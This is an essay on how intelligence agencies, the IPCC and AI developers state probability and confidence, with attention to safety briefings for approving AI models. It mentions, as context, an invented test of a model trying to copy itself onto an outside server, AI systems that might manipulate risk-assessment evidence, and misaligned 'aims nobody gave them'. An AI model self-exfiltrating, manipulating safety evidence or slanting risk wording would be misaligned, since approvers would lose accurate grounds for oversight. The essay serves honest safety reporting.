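# Standardized probability and confidence language for reporting safety evidence to decision-makers

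## Likelihood, confidence and evidence in a safety briefing

Standardized probability language is a fixed set of words that an institution requires its authors to use when they state how sure they are. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to the US intelligence agencies it oversees, assigns a range of percentages to each of a short list of phrases, such as "likely" and "very unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a comparable scheme for its authors, set out in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010) by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues. Both schemes serve readers who must act on analysis they did not do themselves.

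At companies that build advanced AI, a person or board must approve a model before it is trained further, put into use or released to the public. This approver rarely reads the test logs and relies on a safety briefing, a short document that summarizes the safety evidence. Some developers also publish a longer risk report, in which they argue how much danger their models pose. Whether a fixed vocabulary would make these documents more honest, especially when an AI system writes them, depends on what "honest" means here.

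### One result, three sentences

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could carry out a dangerous task unaided, such as copying itself onto an outside server. The case is invented. Testers give the model 200 separate attempts and it fails every time. The briefing has room for one sentence on this, and its author could write any of the following:

- "The model showed no ability to complete the task."
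- "It is very unlikely that the model would complete the task."
- "The tests cannot exclude a success rate of one attempt in 67."

An approver who reads "no ability" will probably sign without asking questions, but one who reads that the model succeeded in "one attempt in 67" will want to know how many attempts it will get.

The figure of one in 67 comes from a calculation familiar in medicine. If the model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then it fails N times in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/N), the highest success rate reasonably consistent with the failures. The reinforcement-learning paper *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the same formula for any chosen confidence level. For 200 failures, the result is 1.49%, or about one in 67. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*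 (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for any series of more than 30 operations without a complication, which is to divide three by the number of cases. Here that gives 3/200, or 1.5%.

Given this figure, "no ability" is too strong a claim. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average would still fail 200 times in a row about 82% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), an analysis of tests in which people try to provoke harmful behavior, argues that laboratories should publish the upper limit as well as reporting that they saw no harmful outputs.

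"Very unlikely" has a different problem because its range depends on the scheme. The IPCC uses it for 0 to 10%, which includes 1.5%. The American directive uses it for 5 to 20%, so an analyst with 1.5% in mind would have to write "almost no chance" or "remote" instead. Even the numerical sentence can be framed in ways that affect how people read it, since "succeeds up to 1.5% of the time" and "fails at least 98.5% of the time" make the same claim but emphasize different outcomes. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and they suggest giving both.

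None of the three sentences states how many attempts the model will make. At 1.49% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 78%. The risk is higher if the model can save its progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four steps in sequence, where testers had seen ten failures and no successes at each step. It calculates how many attempts an AI agent could make before this record stopped supporting the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. The limit is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps each step it has passed.

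### Probability, basis and evidence

An approver needs to learn three things from the briefing, each with its own vocabulary: how probable the harm is, how solid the basis for that estimate is, and what the evidence consists of.

Estimative language is wording that states how probable a judgment is, such as "likely" or "remote". When an institution officially ties such a word to a range of probabilities, the word becomes a likelihood term and the range is its band. For example, "very unlikely" is a likelihood term in the IPCC's scheme, with a band of 0 to 10%. Some writers use the words-plus-numbers format, which prints the band beside the term, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)".

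A confidence level is a rating, usually low, moderate (or medium) or high, of how solid the basis for a judgment is. It is different from the "95% confidence" of statisticians, which describes how often a calculation like the one above would mislead if repeated many times. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors that a confidence level is not a probability. A required vocabulary is a fixed list of likelihood terms and confidence levels that authors must use.

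The same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. If the model had succeeded in 100 of the 200 trials, "roughly even chance" would be a well-founded estimate for a single attempt. A team that had run no trials might write the same phrase because it had no idea. The IPCC's guidance rules out the second use and says that an author who lacks knowledge should describe the state of the evidence instead of writing "about as likely as not".

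A record of 200 failures in 200 attempts can hide the same difference. Two briefings might both put the success rate below 1.5%, one based on 200 attempts with 200 different starting instructions and the other on eight instructions that the testers ran 25 times each. In the second, one badly worded instruction spoils 25 results. Kaur applies a standard correction for such clusters, dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. With m at 25 and ρ at a modest 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 200 trials are worth about 59 independent ones and the upper limit rises from 1.5% to roughly 5%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but it certainly raises the limit.

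A test that is too hard for even a capable model will also produce 200 failures. Testers can check for this with a positive control, in which they run the same procedure on a reference model that they know has the skill. In Kaur's illustration, a skilled team gets the harmful behavior out of a dangerous model 90% of the time and out of an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign by that team is then nine times as probable if the model is acceptable as if it is dangerous. A set of fixed prompts on which a dangerous model misbehaves once in a thousand and an acceptable one half as often would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to provide equally strong evidence. The number of trials is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Kaur finds that laboratories often build reference models but almost never report how often the test succeeds on them.

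Two analysts can also reach different estimates from the same evidence. Suppose a model fails all 200 attempts at a task. An analyst who starts with no view, and treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, will estimate the rate at 1/202, or 0.5%, by the usual Bayesian calculation. A colleague may know that a slightly weaker model from the same developer succeeded in 5 of 100 attempts. Counting those attempts in full alongside the 200 failures gives 5 in 300, or 1.7%. Both calculations are correct. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), a paper by Winkler, Smith and Fryback on estimating the chance of events that have not yet happened, supports the colleague's approach. It advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and warns that a cautious upper limit can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision.

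Everything above describes the test, but the approver is deciding about deployment, where users phrase things differently and an attacker has months. Kaur shows that a clean test puts no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment unless one assumes some link between the two settings. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that link as an explicit assumption and note that their audit does not test it. A likelihood term in a briefing can easily hide this assumption, because "very unlikely" reads the same whether it describes the 200 trials or the next two years.

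Real documents show the same separation. In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised its estimate of the risk that its models might act in high-stakes settings on aims that nobody gave them from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company said that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had changed the rating to reflect uncertainty. A reader who saw only the new rating could not have known that it changed because the basis for it had weakened. By contrast, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support an earlier "very low" rating.

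For the invented finding, a briefing that stated likelihood, confidence and evidence separately might read: "Success on any single attempt is very unlikely (less than 10%). Our confidence in this estimate is low. It rests on 200 failed trials built from eight instructions, with no reference model for comparison, and we did not test whether the model could save its progress between attempts." The last sentence is the one an approver can act on, because "low confidence" alone does not show whether the remedy is more trials, a positive control or a different test.

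### What "honest" and "uniform" mean

People who call for honest safety documents may mean any of three things by "honest", and a briefing can be honest in one sense but not in another.

Wording is sincere when it matches the writer's own estimate of the probability. An author who privately puts the risk at 15% but writes "remote" to avoid delaying a launch is being insincere, whatever happens afterwards. The same standard applies to language models, but researchers cannot look up a model's probability estimate directly and have to infer it, for instance by asking separately for a number.

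A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. If a calibrated developer rates 100 separate dangers "very unlikely (less than 10%)", no more than about ten of them should occur. Calibration is a property of a track record, so one briefing on one model can hardly be called calibrated or uncalibrated. This is a problem for catastrophic risks, because nobody wants enough catastrophes to occur to build a long record of outcomes.

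A term is understood as meant when the reader takes from it the probability the writer intended. ODNI treats this as part of accuracy. In its view, the customer should receive the message the analyst meant to send. If the writer of a briefing means 1.5% and the approver understands one in a million, the sentence has failed, even though the writer was sincere and the estimate sound.

Probability statements can also be calibrated without being sincere. A drafter might believe that one model has a 20% chance of causing some harm and that another has none, but write "10%" for both. Over many such pairs, if the drafter's private estimates are right, harm will follow in 10% of cases, and the record will look perfectly calibrated even though the drafter believed none of the statements in it.

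That example is close to what "uniform" means here, which is that the same words appear whatever the evidence. A short list of required terms doesn't make language uniform in this sense if writers choose "remote" for one finding and "roughly even chance" for the next, as the list's designers intended. The concern is a briefing that calls every finding "very unlikely" with "moderate confidence", whether it rests on 200 trials or 20,000. Such a briefing could be well calibrated on average, but the approver couldn't use it to tell the worrying finding from the harmless one. ODNI warns analysts against boilerplate when they explain whether a judgment has changed. In AI, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "very low, but not fully negligible", and phrases like this are easy to carry over from one document to the next.

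### Machine drafts and human signatures

The question is pressing now because AI systems have begun to write and check such documents, while people still sign the decision. The CIA plans AI tools that help draft key judgments and compare drafts with its standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company experts draft each risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The policy also anticipates a stage at which AI systems do much of the research and analysis behind the risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The Next Web reports that Anthropic already had a Claude model review the draft of its August 2026 risk report, with access to internal messages and code. In a 24-minute review, Claude found the section it reviewed candid on the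 whole but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports", and the company published the criticism.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe that a good safety document used to be evidence that its authors understood the system, because nobody could write one otherwise. AI-generated text can look coherent without anyone having that understanding. An approver with little time then relies even more on the rating in the summary, so that rating needs to be right. On June 25, 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card, the public description of a model and its safety tests, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The executive summary had rated the alignment risk "low", while the body of the document rated it "very low".

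## The intelligence agencies' rules for probability words

The two ratings in Anthropic's system card were worded differently, so a careful reader could spot the conflict. A conflict is much harder to spot when people approve the same words but mean different things by them. In 1951, American intelligence officers found that they had been doing this, possibly for months, and that discovery led to the scale that US analysts must use today.

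### "Serious possibility"

Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which reviewed the US government's most authoritative forecasts, the National Intelligence Estimates. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for the CIA's in-house journal, he recalls a March 1951 estimate that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent asked his fellow board members what they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, with the rest spread in between. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had spent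 five months agreeing on wording without agreeing on what it meant.

Some twenty experts had worked on the draft, and a committee under the director of central intelligence had given it a final review, but none of them caught the problem. More reviewers would probably not have helped, because one member who believed 20% and another who believed 80% could both sign "serious possibility", though not the same number.

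### Kent's table

Kent and a fellow board member, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary by attaching odds to 11 phrases. They soon realized that the evidence in intelligence work could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. So they started again from the numbers and kept only five steps between certainty and impossibility. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), a history of how US agencies have expressed uncertainty, reprints the result. The last column below gives the band calculated from each margin.

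| Kent's phrase | Probability | Margin | Implied band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | none | none |
| Almost certain | 93% | give or take about 6% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | give or take about 12% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | give or take about 10% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | give or take about 10% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | give or take about 5% | 2–12% |
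| Impossibility | 0% | none | none |

Kent's bands leave gaps, so an analyst who puts a danger at 1%, 15% or 61% has no phrase for it. The scale is also asymmetrical, since Kent puts "probable" at 75% but "probably not" at 30% rather than 25%. He was not strict about the 30% figure. In a note to readers, he explains "unlikely", which he treats as a synonym for "probably not", as about one chance in four.

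In that note, Kent writes that if an estimate calls it unlikely that Castro will try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, the reader should understand that there is about a 25% chance that he will. Kent also saw a problem with his own scale. A 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but an analyst who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will sound much more dismissive than he means to. Kent's only remedy was to use more words. This problem is normal in safety briefings, because most of the dangers an approver reads about fall in the lower half of the scale, and a likelihood term doesn't indicate how bad the event would be.

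Kent reserved "possible" for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analyst cannot estimate. In a race with ten horses, he says, it is possible that any of them will win, even the one with three legs, but the odds against that horse are overwhelming. Because the word covers everything between 0 and 100%, it must not take a modifier, as in "serious possibility", "distinct possibility" or "just possible". The same rule applies to "may", "might" and "could". Used sparingly, an unmodified "possible" would alert readers to a contingency they should plan for even though nobody could put odds on it. Kent admitted that in ordinary speech the word also means a low probability, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20%, so a reader who does not know the rule will take it as a low estimate when the analyst meant to give no estimate.

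### The poets

Some of Kent's colleagues ignored the chart and some laughed at it. Others argued against it, and he called them "poets" and people like himself "mathematicians". He meant "poets" unkindly, but their argument is serious.

The poets held that defining a word on a chart does not change what it means to readers. There are probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and they will read a sentence for its general drift, whatever the writer meant by "probable". If so, a writer who relies on the chart may be worse off than one who knows his words are vague, because he believes he has been precise. One of the poets accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision".

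They also pointed out that analysts often know more than "possible" conveys but not enough for any of the five steps. In Kent's example, an analyst writes that Khrushchev "may well" have had something in the back of his mind, though nobody had the evidence to write "probably". If the rule forces the analyst to write only "may" or drop the sentence, the reader loses a hint that the analyst had reason to give.

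Kent replied that "may well" suggests odds without stating them, which lets the writer avoid responsibility for a judgment. The Yugoslav estimate supports him, because "serious possibility" also suggested odds without stating them, and it could mean anything from 20% to 80%. He conceded the poets' argument about readers, however, writing "I realize the truth in the above; I am not reconciled; I deplore it." Only tests on readers can settle that argument, because it is about how people read.

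The "poets", Kent's name for analysts who resisted fixed meanings for probability words, prevailed for several decades. Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary, partly because nobody could tell the director of central intelligence that a phrase he had just written was against the rules. The Defense Intelligence Agency printed the table inside the covers of its estimates in the 1970s and tried out percentages in 1976, but Marchio quotes an officer who wrote in 1982 that the poets seemed to be "in the ascendancy" again.

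### What the text box defined

The intelligence failure over Iraq renewed attention to probability language. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and in March 2005 a presidential commission criticized analysts for failing to state the basis for their most critical judgments. Soon afterwards the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, began including a box titled "What We Mean When We Say" in them. Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013) reproduces the version from the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program.

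The box states that phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess" do not introduce facts or proof. It lists seven likelihood terms in order, from "remote" to "almost certainly", but gives no percentages, so a reader learns only their order and which ones lie above or below an even chance. Analysts use "might" and "may" when they cannot assess the likelihood, much as Kent wanted. They use "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely event that they mention because its consequences would be serious.

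Intelligence analysts report their confidence in a judgment separately from its probability. High confidence generally means that the judgment rests on high-quality information, or that the nature of the issue allows a solid judgment. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration needed for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that analysts have significant concerns about the sources.

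The opening sentence of the Iran estimate gave "high confidence" that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003, but no likelihood term. The box defines that rating as describing the information behind a judgment, so readers had to guess whether the analysts put the probability at 80% or 99%. Most of the confusion, though, came from the word "program", which a footnote defined to exclude Iran's declared uranium enrichment, the activity that worried the White House most. Readers took the sentence to mean that the danger had receded, and President Bush called it "eye-popping". Treverton notes that the main finding held up for years but that policy officials still felt blindsided. Careful definitions of "likely" and "high confidence" could not help readers who misunderstood which event the analysts were describing.

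### The American and British scales

In 2004 Congress required a check on whether intelligence products properly expressed uncertainty. In 2007 Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, required all US intelligence agencies to express it properly. The 2015 revision added the percentages. Marchio, who saw the proposal during drafting, describes its scale as an adaptation of Kent's table. Later technical amendments covered matters such as annual training in the standards.

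British agencies use their own scale, the Probability Yardstick. It grew out of work by the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm in the early 2000s, and the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) produced the current version. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the ranges in the right-hand columns below.

| US band | US terms (either row) | British band | British term |
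|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance / remote | above 0 to about 5% | remote chance |
| 5–20% | very unlikely / highly improbable | about 10–20% | highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | unlikely / improbable | about 25–35% | unlikely |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance / roughly even odds | about 40% to under 50% | realistic possibility |
| 55–80% | likely / probable | about 55–75% | likely or probable |
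| 80–95% | very likely / highly probable | about 80–90% | highly likely |
| 95–99% | almost certain / nearly certain | about 95% to under 100% | almost certain |

The American terms form two parallel rows of seven. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to stay within one row, and those who mix rows must add a disclaimer saying that the paired terms mean the same thing. This keeps readers from looking for a difference between "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next. The bands run from 1 to 99% without the gaps in Kent's scale, but adjacent bands share edges, so a 20% danger is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

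The British scale deliberately leaves gaps between its terms because, as Defence Intelligence (2023) explains, a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. The gaps soften the boundaries without removing them, since an analyst whose estimate is 22% still has to round it up or down. They also leave no term for an exactly even chance. The oddest term is "realistic possibility", because Kent tried to ban adding adjectives to "possibility", though the British scale does give the phrase a numerical range. Someone who reads both British and American reports could easily misunderstand them, because a 42% danger is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one.

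Kent started with numbers and looked for words to fit them, while PHIA says it matched its ranges as closely as it could to what an average reader already understands by each term. This partly answers the objections of Kent's "poets". PHIA prefers words to exact percentages because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and it discourages "might" because the word implies a judgment without making clear what it is. Its companion standards also say that a judgment should be falsifiable, meaning it should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe (PHIA, 2025). Following that standard would have helped with the Iran estimate.

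The American directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, which rules out phrases like "we assess with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" nuclear material, from the 2007 estimate. Analysts must explain what causes their uncertainty, such as old information, gaps in knowledge or the nature of the question, and how far the judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change the level of uncertainty. An approver could use these indicators to see which further test or observation would justify a new decision.

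### What does "low confidence" mean?

The directive does not define high, moderate and low confidence. It lists what an analyst's confidence "may be based on", including the evidence, the logic and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but does not specify how much of each a rating requires. Researchers at the National Intelligence University looked into the reasons in a 2019 paper that ODNI released in 2024.

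Confidence ratings became mandatory before the agencies had agreed on what they meant. Analysts in the 1950s used "confidence" mostly for margins of error around estimated numbers, such as Soviet production figures, and Kent's essay does not discuss confidence. Explicit ratings were rare until the early 2000s. The 2007 directive required every agency to state its level of confidence in its judgments but did not define the levels. Most agencies adopted the council's three grades but applied them differently. All put the quality of the sources first, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. After complaints from senior readers, the deputy director responsible for integrating intelligence issued guidance in 2013 telling analysts to state probability and confidence separately, and the 2015 directive adopted the idea. Agencies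 were still rewriting their instructions at the end of 2018, when "moderate" had apparently become the default rating.

The researchers trace the confusion to the quality of the evidence, which affects both how probable an event looks and how far one should trust that estimate. To show that the two measures are distinct but connected, they compare two statements about imaginary countries. They call it plausible to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, but nonsensical to say with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will. Both statements put the confidence rating in a separate sentence, so the directive's ban would not prevent either.

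Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, had made a similar complaint about the Iran estimate in *Estimative Language, Then and Now* (Lewis, 2008). He asked how analysts could call something probable on the basis of evidence in which they have little confidence, and he suspected that such wording lets officials disregard findings they dislike. Simple arithmetic supports the objection in Sylvania's case. Suppose the chance of an invasion on any given day is one in 10,000. To raise that to 95%, an analyst needs evidence about 190,000 times as probable if an invasion is coming as if it is not. Fragmentary or questionable evidence could hardly be that strong.

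The argument depends on a low starting probability, which not every question has. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who, without running any tests, tells a patient that she very probably does not have a certain disease, simply because the disease is rare.

In September 2007, Israel bombed al-Kibar, a building in the Syrian desert that US officials were sure was a nuclear reactor. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), they described matching dozens of ground photographs to satellite images, window by window, and said that the site had no power lines to carry electricity away. But they had found no plant to extract plutonium for a bomb. *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* (Crail, 2008) reports that they rated the conclusion that the reactor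 served a weapons program "low-confidence". Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, had given the president the same rating, although he recalls having no doubt: "This is part of a Syrian weapons program. Of course it is." He gave the low rating because he had little direct evidence of the rest of the program, but he was certain because of background reasoning about why a country would build such a reactor in secret.

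So the pair can make sense, but only for one meaning of "confidence". Friedman and Zeckhauser separate three:

- how reliable the available evidence is, or in other words how little the judgment depends on what the analyst believed beforehand;
- how wide the range of reasonable opinion is;
- how much the estimate would be likely to change with further investigation.

Hayden's rating was about the first meaning. Under the second, "almost certainly" is hard to reconcile with "low confidence". If an analyst averages all the estimates she finds reasonable and arrives at 95%, estimates of 50% or lower can carry at most a tenth of the weight, because any more would pull the average below 95%. The same arithmetic applies to the third meaning: an analyst who now says 95% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance that new information will bring her down to 50%. Probabilities nearer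 the middle allow much more variation. An average of 60% is compatible with giving more than half the weight to estimates of 30% or lower, so "probably" with "low confidence", the wording that annoyed Lewis, is coherent in all three senses.

The distinction matters because each meaning bears on a different part of a decision. By Hayden's account, President Bush declined to bomb al-Kibar because his policy of striking first required an imminent threat, and a low-confidence judgment could not justify a strike. The reliability of the evidence mattered because he would have had to defend the bombing. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that waiting carried little risk, since analysts thought the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material and could keep collecting information in the meantime. Waiting was riskier in the case of Osama bin Laden's suspected hideout in Pakistan. President Obama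 asked for more intelligence in fall 2010, but by spring 2011 the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and every week of delay raised the risk that the occupants would leave. He ordered the raid although senior CIA officials disagreed about the odds that bin Laden was there. The head of the agency's bin Laden team put them at 95%, and its deputy director put them at 60%.

An approver who reads "low confidence" in a safety briefing needs to know whether the evidence could justify the decision to outsiders and whether another month of testing would be likely to change the estimate. The British method partly answers both questions. PHIA's analysts assess the information base, the rigor of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject before rating confidence high, moderate or low. A supporting statement explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where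 appropriate, how to reduce it. The single grade still combines these different factors, but the statement separates them. The American directive similarly requires analysts to explain the causes of uncertainty.

### Proposals to change the American scale

The university's researchers offered four options for confidence levels: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it with something else, or do nothing. They suspected that the concept itself was flawed, so they doubted that better guidance would be enough. They did not choose an option and asked readers to vote.

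More recent proposals come from opinion pieces, including one in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. It would extend the standards to AI tools, including the data and prompts behind their output, while keeping the probability bands unchanged. It also asks that dashboards and graphics show uncertainty as written reports do, because a polished image can convey more certainty than the underlying intelligence supports.

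A former analyst goes further in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* and proposes cutting the seven terms to four. The analyst, who has written or edited thousands of assessments, says that only a tiny percentage used the official framework, and that analysts write "likely" and "unlikely" without consulting the scale and waste time debating whether something is "likely" or "very likely". This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a required vocabulary can exist for years without people following it. The analyst also complains that the scale demands forecasts to within five percentage points, but this is mistaken. The American bands for "likely" and "unlikely" are each 25 points wide, and only the two at the extremes are narrower than ten.

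Fewer terms would be easier to remember, but they would describe rare and serious events less precisely. The proposal puts "possible" at 30 to 50% and "quite unlikely" at less than 30%. If everything below 30% shared one term, a 1% chance of disaster would be described the same way as a 29% chance. The proposal would also assign a range to "possible", the one word that Kent wanted to keep free of odds.

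## The IPCC's rules for confidence and likelihood terms

Under the American directive, analysts should state both likelihood and confidence, but separately. IPCC authors usually give only one. They follow a guidance note that Mastrandrea and 12 colleagues wrote in 2010 for the panel's fifth assessment of climate research. The IPCC's three working groups cover the physical science of climate, the effects of climate change and the ways to limit it, so the same rules have to work for a physicist with long temperature records and an economist with a handful of studies of one tax.

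### From evidence to confidence

Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each member of a chapter team write down a private estimate of the uncertainty before the group discusses it. Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and they stick too closely to the figures in earlier drafts. If Kent's board had done this in 1951, its members would have seen at once that they disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant.

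The team then rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally strongest when several independent lines of good work support the same conclusion. The team also rates agreement as low, medium or high. A single careful study that nobody disputes would give limited evidence with high agreement. The two ratings are partly related, because consistent evidence tends to produce agreement.

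The evidence and agreement ratings form a grid of nine combinations, which the team uses to choose one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence increases with stronger evidence and greater agreement, but there is no formula, and two teams may assign different levels to the same combination. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports those two ratings without a confidence level. If evidence is robust or agreement is high, but not both, the team assigns a confidence level if it can. Mastrandrea and colleagues give no specific instruction for three combinations, such as medium evidence with medium agreement.

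Authors must also write a traceable account, a passage in the chapter explaining how they got from the evidence to the rating. They should report findings with "low" or "very low" confidence only on matters of major concern, and explain why they are reporting them. That rule would suit a safety briefing, which should include a poorly supported worry only if the possible danger is serious.

Which kind of rating authors use depends on how much they know about the quantity in question. Mastrandrea and colleagues set out six cases:

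| What the authors can establish | What they report |
|---|---|
| A. The quantity is ambiguous or the processes are poorly known | Evidence and agreement only |
| B. The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| C. An order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| D. A range | Likelihood or probability of that range if possible, otherwise confidence |
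| E. The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood term, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| F. A full probability distribution | The distribution itself, for which confidence should be high or very high |

Under Case E, authors should have high confidence before they assign a likelihood to an event. One rating is therefore usually enough, because a reader can take "very likely" as a claim about the evidence too. Under this rule, Michael Hayden could not have paired near-certainty about the Syrian reactor's purpose with low confidence. He would have had to report low confidence without a probability.

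The invented briefing on the model that failed 200 attempts would also break the rule, because it called success "very unlikely" and then rated its confidence as low. An IPCC author would probably report only "limited evidence". Agreement would also be hard to rate until an outside evaluator repeats the work, because only one team has run the tests. The rule keeps authors from using a precise-looking term when testing is limited, but the approver still has to decide and, without an estimate from the authors, will make a private one.

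The strongest rating in the scheme is a plain statement of fact with no confidence or likelihood term, which authors may use where evidence and understanding are overwhelming. This works only if they rate every other finding. If a briefing's authors forget to qualify some findings, an approver cannot tell an established fact from an oversight.

### Nested ranges

The likelihood scale has seven standard terms. Mastrandrea and colleagues also allow three from the previous assessment, which the table marks with an asterisk.

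| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50 to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Every range except "about as likely as not" extends to 0 or 100%, so a "virtually certain" outcome is also "very likely" and "likely". An IPCC author who writes "likely" therefore means at least 66%, with no lower ceiling than 100%. The American bands don't overlap, so an American analyst who writes "likely" is ruling out anything above 80%. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the IPCC boundaries as "fuzzy", so a finding at 65% can still be called "likely".

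The IPCC and American systems both call an event with a 70% probability "likely", but the term means at least 66% in the IPCC's system and 55 to 80% in the American one. Both call a 92% event "very likely", which means at least 90% in the IPCC's system and at least 80% in the American one. More importantly, if a cautious author calls the 92% event "likely", the statement is true but weak under the IPCC's definitions and false under the American ones.

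Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the wording that conveys the most information. An author who can support 92% should therefore write "very likely" rather than "likely", or preferably, if the information allows it, give a range such as 90–95% with no term. A reader who sees "likely" without a range can infer that the authors could not support 90%, but cannot tell whether they had good grounds for about 70% or knew only that the figure was above 66%.

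The IPCC's nested ranges suit safety tests, which often produce a limit on one side only. If the 200 failed attempts were independent, the 1.5% upper limit supports "extremely unlikely" (0–5%), and 299 failed attempts would support "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) by the same calculation. The nearest American term, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5%, and no number of failed attempts can show that the true rate is at least 1%.

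The bottom of the IPCC's scale is coarse for grave dangers, however. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a chance of one in 100 and a chance of one in a million. An approver might accept the second and refuse the first, but can tell them apart only if given a number.

Nesting also makes it easy to calculate the minimum probability of a chain of findings. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to rate a cause and its effect separately when one finding depends on another. Suppose a briefing rates an attacker "likely" to get past one safeguard and, if that happens, "likely" to get past the next. Multiplying the two minimums (66% × 66%) gives about 44%, so the attacker can be less likely than not to get past both. Two "unlikely" steps give at most 11%, provided that the second rating assumes the first step has already happened.

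Miscalibration is also harder to detect on a nested scale. If authors call 100 findings "likely" and all 100 turn out to be true, their record fits the IPCC's definition, but the same record from American analysts would show that they had been too cautious.

### The same word in three vocabularies

The table puts Kent's scale beside the two modern ones and adds the term that each gives to three sample probabilities.

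| | Kent | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" or "probable" | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| "Very likely" | not on the scale (nearest is "almost certain", 87–99%) | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| "Unlikely" | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Term for 70% | probable | likely or probable | likely |
| Term for 92% | almost certain | very likely or highly probable | very likely |
| Term for 15% | none | very unlikely or highly improbable | unlikely |

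The American and IPCC ranges for "very likely" overlap only from 90 to 95%. A probability of 85% is "very likely" on the American scale, but the strongest IPCC term for it is "likely". A probability of 60% is "likely" on the American scale, while the IPCC allows either "about as likely as not" or "more likely than not".

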